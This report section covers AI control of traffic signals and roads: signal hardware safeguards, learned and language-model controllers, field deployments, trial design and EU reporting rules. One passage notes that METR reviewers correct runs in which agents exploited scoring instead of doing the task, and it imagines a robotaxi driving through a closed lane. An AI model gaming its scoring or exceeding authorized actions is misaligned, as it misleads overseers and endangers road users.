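An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A driving agent with this pattern might handle every ordinary junction and fail at every closure, which a regulator would need to know.

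METR tried to apply the measure to driving in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), counting an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. The data came from a website that combines surveys of Tesla drivers with records from tracking apps. The horizon of Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving system was doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for AI models on software and reasoning tasks. Progress in software may therefore be a poor guide to progress in driving.

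Even the driving figure is rough, because it has the usual weaknesses of disengagement counts and people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't include it because Waymo didn't publish the necessary data.

A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within the actions it was authorized to take. Reviewers at METR look for runs in which an agent got credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and they correct those scores. This makes the measure more accurate, but it still measures only whether the agent finished the task. By that standard, a robotaxi that drove through a closed lane to reach its destination would have completed its trip.

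## AI control of traffic signals and road networks

An agent that controls traffic signals has far fewer actions to choose from than one that drives. It decides which traffic gets a green light and for how long, and hardware at the junction limits those choices. These limits protect road users from the agent's most dangerous mistakes, but not from slower harms such as an ambulance stuck in a queue.

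### How a signal works and what its hardware prevents

A phase is a set of movements that have a green light together, such as north–south traffic going straight on. Between phases, the signal shows yellow and then usually a second or two of red in every direction, so that cars already in the junction can leave it. Pedestrians need longer to clear the road, because crossing 18 metres at 1.2 metres a second takes 15 seconds.

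Cameras, radar or wire loops under the road detect waiting vehicles, and pedestrians press a button. The local controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, uses these inputs to run the timing plan and switch the lamps. It also enforces minimum green and clearance times. An AI agent normally sends the controller a request, such as one for ten more seconds of green, rather than switching the lamps itself.

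A separate device called a conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. Technicians program it with the movements that can safely have a green light at the same time. In a typical American cabinet, if any other combination of greens lasts about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash, often red in every direction, which drivers treat as a four-way stop. The lights normally keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor. Because the monitor checks the voltage on the lamp wires directly, it works even if the controller's software has failed.

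| Failure | Does standard signal hardware stop it? |
|---|---|
| Green for two crossing streams of traffic | Yes, if technicians programmed the monitor correctly |
| Yellow too short | Usually; the controller enforces a minimum, and many monitors check it too |
| Crossing time too short for a slow walker | Only down to the walking speed engineers assumed |
| A three-minute wait for pedestrians | Only if engineers set a maximum wait |
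| A queue that blocks the previous junction | No |
| An ambulance held at a red light | Only with emergency-priority equipment |
| Green for a lane blocked by a crash | No |

Emergency vehicle priority is a separate system. Detroit, for example, is testing one that lets fire engines and ambulances communicate with signals before they arrive, according to CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*.

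Flashing lights are a safe fallback for one junction but a poor one for a whole city. If a faulty update set 200 junctions flashing during rush hour, the congestion could resemble that of the San Francisco power cut, even though every monitor had worked correctly.

### Adaptive and learned control

The simplest signals follow a fixed timetable. Actuated signals extend or end a green light according to the vehicles they detect. Adaptive systems adjust timings across several junctions. An engineer says in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that only about 4 to 5% of US signals are adaptive.

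SCOOT and SCATS are two of the most widely used adaptive signal systems. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) describes a simplified version of both. After each cycle, the program finds the busiest lane in each phase and compares how much of their green time these lanes use. If north–south traffic uses 95% and east–west traffic uses 60%, the program moves some green time to north–south. It also adjusts when neighbouring junctions turn green so that a group of cars can pass through several in a row. Engineers can follow each step and cap the green time for any phase.

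With reinforcement learning, a program tries many signal timings in a simulator and learns which ones earn the highest score. Engineers choose what the score measures, and training does not protect anything the score omits. If the score counts only queuing cars, the program can leave pedestrians waiting for minutes with no penalty.

Most of the evidence for this method comes from simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a learned controller clearly outperformed both fixed-time and actuated control, but at a single simulated junction with no neighbouring junctions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that researchers often use fixed-time signals as the main benchmark, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. Fixed-time signals are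 easier to outperform, so a controller that greatly improves on an old fixed-time plan may not improve on the equipment a city already has.

### A language model in place of a traffic officer

When a crash blocks a junction, a police officer may have to take over the signals. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model could do part of that job. The model reads a short description of the incident and changes the settings of a conventional controller, which still makes the rapid decisions about the lights. A slow model is much better suited to this than to steering a vehicle, because a green light lasts many seconds.

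One of the two controllers they used, called max-pressure, gives each phase a score:

**score = Σ (lane capacity × difference in queue length before and after the junction)**

The phase with the highest score gets the green light. Suppose a crash blocks a lane where 30 cars are queuing, and there are no cars beyond the junction. If the lane's capacity is still set to 1, it scores 30, which is higher than an open lane's score of 20, so the controller gives the green light to cars that can't move. The language model should set the blocked lane's capacity to zero.

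The model also receives similar past cases from a small database, which began with three crashes and three sets of roadworks. A second language-model step checks the reasoning and stores its verdict for next time. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o in 60-minute simulations of one isolated junction. These are the results in heavy traffic with the max-pressure controller:

| Measure | Controller alone | With the full language-model system |
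|---|---|---|
| Average delay after a crash | 305.5 s | 232.3 s |
| Average delay during roadworks | 140.2 s | 134.7 s |
| Ambulance delay, first encounter | 97.6 s | 5.2 s (DeepSeek), 71.0 s (GPT-4o) |
| Ambulance delay, second encounter | 97.6 s | 0 s (DeepSeek), 6.3 s (GPT-4o) |
| Slow walkers who cross in time, first encounter | 29.7% | 84.5% (DeepSeek), 98.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Slow walkers who cross in time, second encounter | 29.7% | 98.6% (both) |

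The 24% reduction in delay after a crash was measured against max-pressure control alone, which had no information about the crash. A fairer comparison would have been a short program that set the capacity of any reported blocked lane to zero. The choice of conventional controller also mattered. In the same crash, the other conventional controller, which predicts traffic a short time ahead, had a delay of 215.9 seconds without a language model, lower than max-pressure's delay with one.

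The database had no cases involving ambulances or slow walkers, so the first encounter with each is the best test of how the system handles an unforeseen incident. In the first encounter with an ambulance, the delay was about 14 times as long with GPT-4o as with DeepSeek, so a city that changed its model would need to repeat the trial.

The pedestrian results show that a poor prompt can cause harm. Slow walkers moved at 0.7 metres a second, so they could cover only 21 metres in the minimum 30-second green, less than the width of eight ordinary lanes. When Wei and colleagues tested DeepSeek without the step-by-step instructions and past cases, only 4.1% finished crossing in time, compared with 84.5% for the full system on its first encounter and 29.7% for the controller alone. The conflict monitor wouldn't have intervened, because no two greens conflicted. A detector that extends the crossing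 time while someone is still in the road would be more dependable.

The simulations also assumed that every incident description was accurate. On a real street, a driver might report the wrong lane, and the model could then shut off the only lane still moving.

Wei and colleagues plan to add a safety filter, a separate program that blocks unacceptable changes. Such a filter could, for example, require every green light to last between 15 and 45 seconds, and keep the conventional setting if the model's output was 60. A working filter blocks every violation of its own rules, so evidence for it should also include tests with corrupted data and a count of harms the rules don't cover, such as a 45-second green that sends cars into a full street.

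### Recommendations that engineers apply

In the largest field programmes, city staff decide whether to change signal timings. Google's Green Light, for example, infers existing timings from Google Maps driving data and recommends changes, which city engineers accept or reject. This corresponds to A1 on the authority scale used earlier. Both the engineers' review and the existing controller can stop a bad recommendation before it affects traffic.

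By May 2025, engineers in Boston had used Green Light at 114 intersections, according to Google (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that, in the second phase, delay fell by an average of 13.5% and unnecessary stops by 20%. The city evaluated the results with INRIX, a traffic-analytics company, so the figures don't depend only on Google's own reporting.

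But the announcement mentions no comparison intersections, and the programme targets places with bad congestion. Some of these places would probably have improved anyway, because congestion at a site chosen during an unusually bad period tends to return towards normal. Boston also carried out 81 conventional retimings that fiscal year and typically makes over 1,000 live adjustments a month, and these could have affected the same traffic.

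Early results from a few sites can make a system look especially effective. Cities Today's *Boston uses AI to reduce stop-go traffic by 50 percent* covered the first four recommendations, at three locations. The average reduction was later 20%.

Green Light's test sites were also easier than many city junctions. Google told Scientific American that it had avoided places with intersecting bus and bike lanes or busy pedestrian crossings. Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit. Engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the advice because they had deliberately set signals to favour buses or discourage traffic through residential areas. These cases are good evidence that human review matters. Green Light's results can't support letting the software act alone, because engineers filtered out some of its mistakes.

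An agent can be rolled out widely without gaining more authority. In June 2026, Washington's transport department, DDOT, announced it was extending a signal-monitoring platform from a pilot at more than 50 intersections to over 1,600. The software measures performance and identifies possible improvements, but engineers still change the timings.

### Software that controls live roads

VivaCity, a British company, has used machine learning to directly control live junctions in Cambridge, Peterborough and Greater Manchester. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports a 23% cut in journey times at one junction in Salford in 2021, after four years of trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester. In Cambridge, the system matched the existing one for motor traffic but did not improve on it.

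The Cambridge result is less striking but more informative, because the comparison was with a well-established British control system, MOVA, that engineers had recently recalibrated. Outdated MOVA settings therefore can't explain the result. VivaCity says the evaluation was independent. Connecting Cambridgeshire also reports significant benefits for walking and cycling, but neither account gives crash figures.

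The best-documented case of reinforcement learning on a public road involves speed limits rather than traffic lights. In March 2024, Tennessee began using it to set the limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the system's first six months and about 34 million decisions.

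The developers trained the software in a simulator, then ran it on live traffic data for more than two months without letting it change the speed limit signs. Each later release went through about a month of similar tests and then an acceptance check before it was installed. Fixed rules correct the software's choices. For example, the limit can't drop by more than 10 miles an hour from one sign to the next as drivers approach a queue.

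The learned software made up to 98% of its decisions without correction, according to the paper. That figure excludes signs with a lower maximum limit, which the software wasn't trained for. Even without those signs, the rules changed 13.5% of its eastbound choices in the peak hour. This has little effect on the overall figure because quiet hours make up most of the total.

When traffic ahead was moving below 30 miles an hour, the learned software would have warned drivers with the correct speed limit 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based software. The researchers measured this with a dense network of roadside cameras. When they used the learned software's own, coarser radar data instead, its score was 98.0%, so checking the software against its own sensors would have hidden most of its missed warnings.

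The crash evidence is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate. These are the figures behind it:

| Crashes per month | Year before the signs | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the signs showed, or would have shown, a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The 26% seems to come from adding a 14% fall in the first row to a 12% rise in the second. Total crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes would otherwise have risen, as they did on nearby roads, but they don't provide figures for those roads.

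The data also do not isolate the effect of the learned software. The "after" year began in June 2023, so the older software ran the signs for nearly three-quarters of it. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, a promising result for variable speed limits in general. The researchers call all these results preliminary.

The system ran for six months with staged releases and recorded corrections, which is much closer to sustained deployment than anything in the review of 42 groups of language-model studies. However, it has had no independent audit, since the people who built it also evaluated it.

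### Why less delay doesn't mean more safety

Average vehicle delay does not measure a signal's effect on safety. A signal can reduce delay by letting cars arrive at higher speeds, which makes crash injuries worse, or by giving pedestrians fewer chances to cross, and those who wait too long may cross on red.

Improving traffic flow at one junction can make delays worse at the next. Suppose an agent saves 1,000 drivers ten seconds each at one junction, but the traffic it releases delays 800 drivers by 15 seconds each at the next. Drivers save 10,000 seconds at the first junction and lose 12,000 at the second, a net loss of 2,000 seconds. If the second queue blocks a fire station, the harm is greater than that figure suggests. A trial therefore has to measure traffic on the surrounding streets as well as at the junctions the agent controls.

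### A trial that could justify wider use

Suppose a city wants an agent to set green times directly at 60 junctions on 12 corridors. The following design uses illustrative numbers.

1. **Six months in shadow mode.** Engineers record how often the agent's proposals would break a limit. The city also measures normal conditions. A bus authority near San Francisco plans several months of such measurements before it activates a new signal-priority system, according to Mass Transit's *LAVTA selects LYT to modernize transit signal priority across Tri Valley region*.
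2. **Three months at four junctions.** These include a busy crossing and a hospital route, because easy sites say little about difficult ones. An engineer watches and can restore the old plan. The city also cuts the data link on purpose to check that each controller returns to that plan without skipping a clearance time.
3. **A year of staggered rollout.** The city draws lots to decide the order. Three corridors start in the first month, three after four months and three after eight. The last three keep their old control all year, and the corridors are far enough apart that traffic rarely spills from one to another.

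Before the rollout, engineers retime all 12 corridors. Otherwise the trial would partly measure the benefit of new settings over neglected ones.

Corridors still waiting for the agent show how delay would have changed without it. Suppose average delay falls from 60 to 51 seconds on corridors with the agent and from 58 to 55 seconds on those still waiting. The estimated effect of the agent is a reduction of (60 − 51) − (58 − 55) = 6 seconds, rather than the 9 seconds that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

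Crashes are too rare for the trial to settle the safety question. If a junction averages two injury crashes a year, the number of junction-years needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction is roughly:

**7.85 × (2 + 1.6) / (2 − 1.6)² ≈ 177**

The 7.85 comes from requiring 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Reaching that power would take about three years, even with 60 junctions in each group. The city should keep counting crashes after the trial, and in the meantime use cameras to count conflicts, in which two road users come within, say, 1.5 seconds of colliding. Conflicts are common enough to compare, but they are a useful warning only if they correlate with crashes at similar junctions.

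The city sets its stopping rules before the trial starts:

| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens or shortened clearance times | One case caused by the agent's request | Old plans return everywhere |
| Pedestrian waits | More than 1% above two minutes in a day | Old plan returns at that junction |
| Queues | One blocks another junction for two minutes | Old plans return along the corridor |
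| Emergency vehicles | One held for over 30 seconds by the agent's timing | Old plans return on emergency routes |
| Serious conflicts | 25% more than on comparison corridors over a month | Rollout pauses for an outside review |
| Injury crashes | Any in which signal timing may have contributed | Engineers examine the logs before the next corridor starts |

Conflict counts vary by chance, so a 25% rise may be a false alarm. For that reason, a rise of that size pauses the rollout instead of ending it. The city should also report pedestrian waiting times for each crossing, because a good citywide average could hide a crossing where people always wait three minutes.

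If the agent passes, the evidence supports using that version on similar corridors with the same limits, but not adding a language model that rewrites those limits after a crash.

### Reporting and audit

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its developer intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that detects pedestrians and extends their crossing time fits this definition well. If an agent only reduces delay, its developer might argue that the conflict monitor performs the safety function, so cities shouldn't assume that the law covers every signal agent.

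The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The developer of a high-risk road traffic system can carry out the required conformity assessment itself, so the Act doesn't guarantee an independent audit.

The developer must also report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Indirect harm counts, so a fatal ambulance delay could qualify if the signal contributed to it. A near miss would not qualify, nor would months of long pedestrian waits that injured nobody.

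These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for traffic management to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval under EU law, the date is 2 August 2028. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. The rules generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

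The United States has a national crash-reporting order for vehicles but no equivalent for AI agents that control traffic signals, so nobody has to tell a federal agency when an agent's signal timing contributes to a crash. A police report may note that a signal was broken, but a signal that correctly followed a bad timing plan would appear to be working.

A city can close much of this gap by requiring its supplier, under the contract, to log every timing change, the software version used, and each time the controller or an engineer overrode the agent. An auditor could then check a random sample of log entries against conflict-monitor records, ambulance journeys and street video, all of which are recorded independently of the agent.
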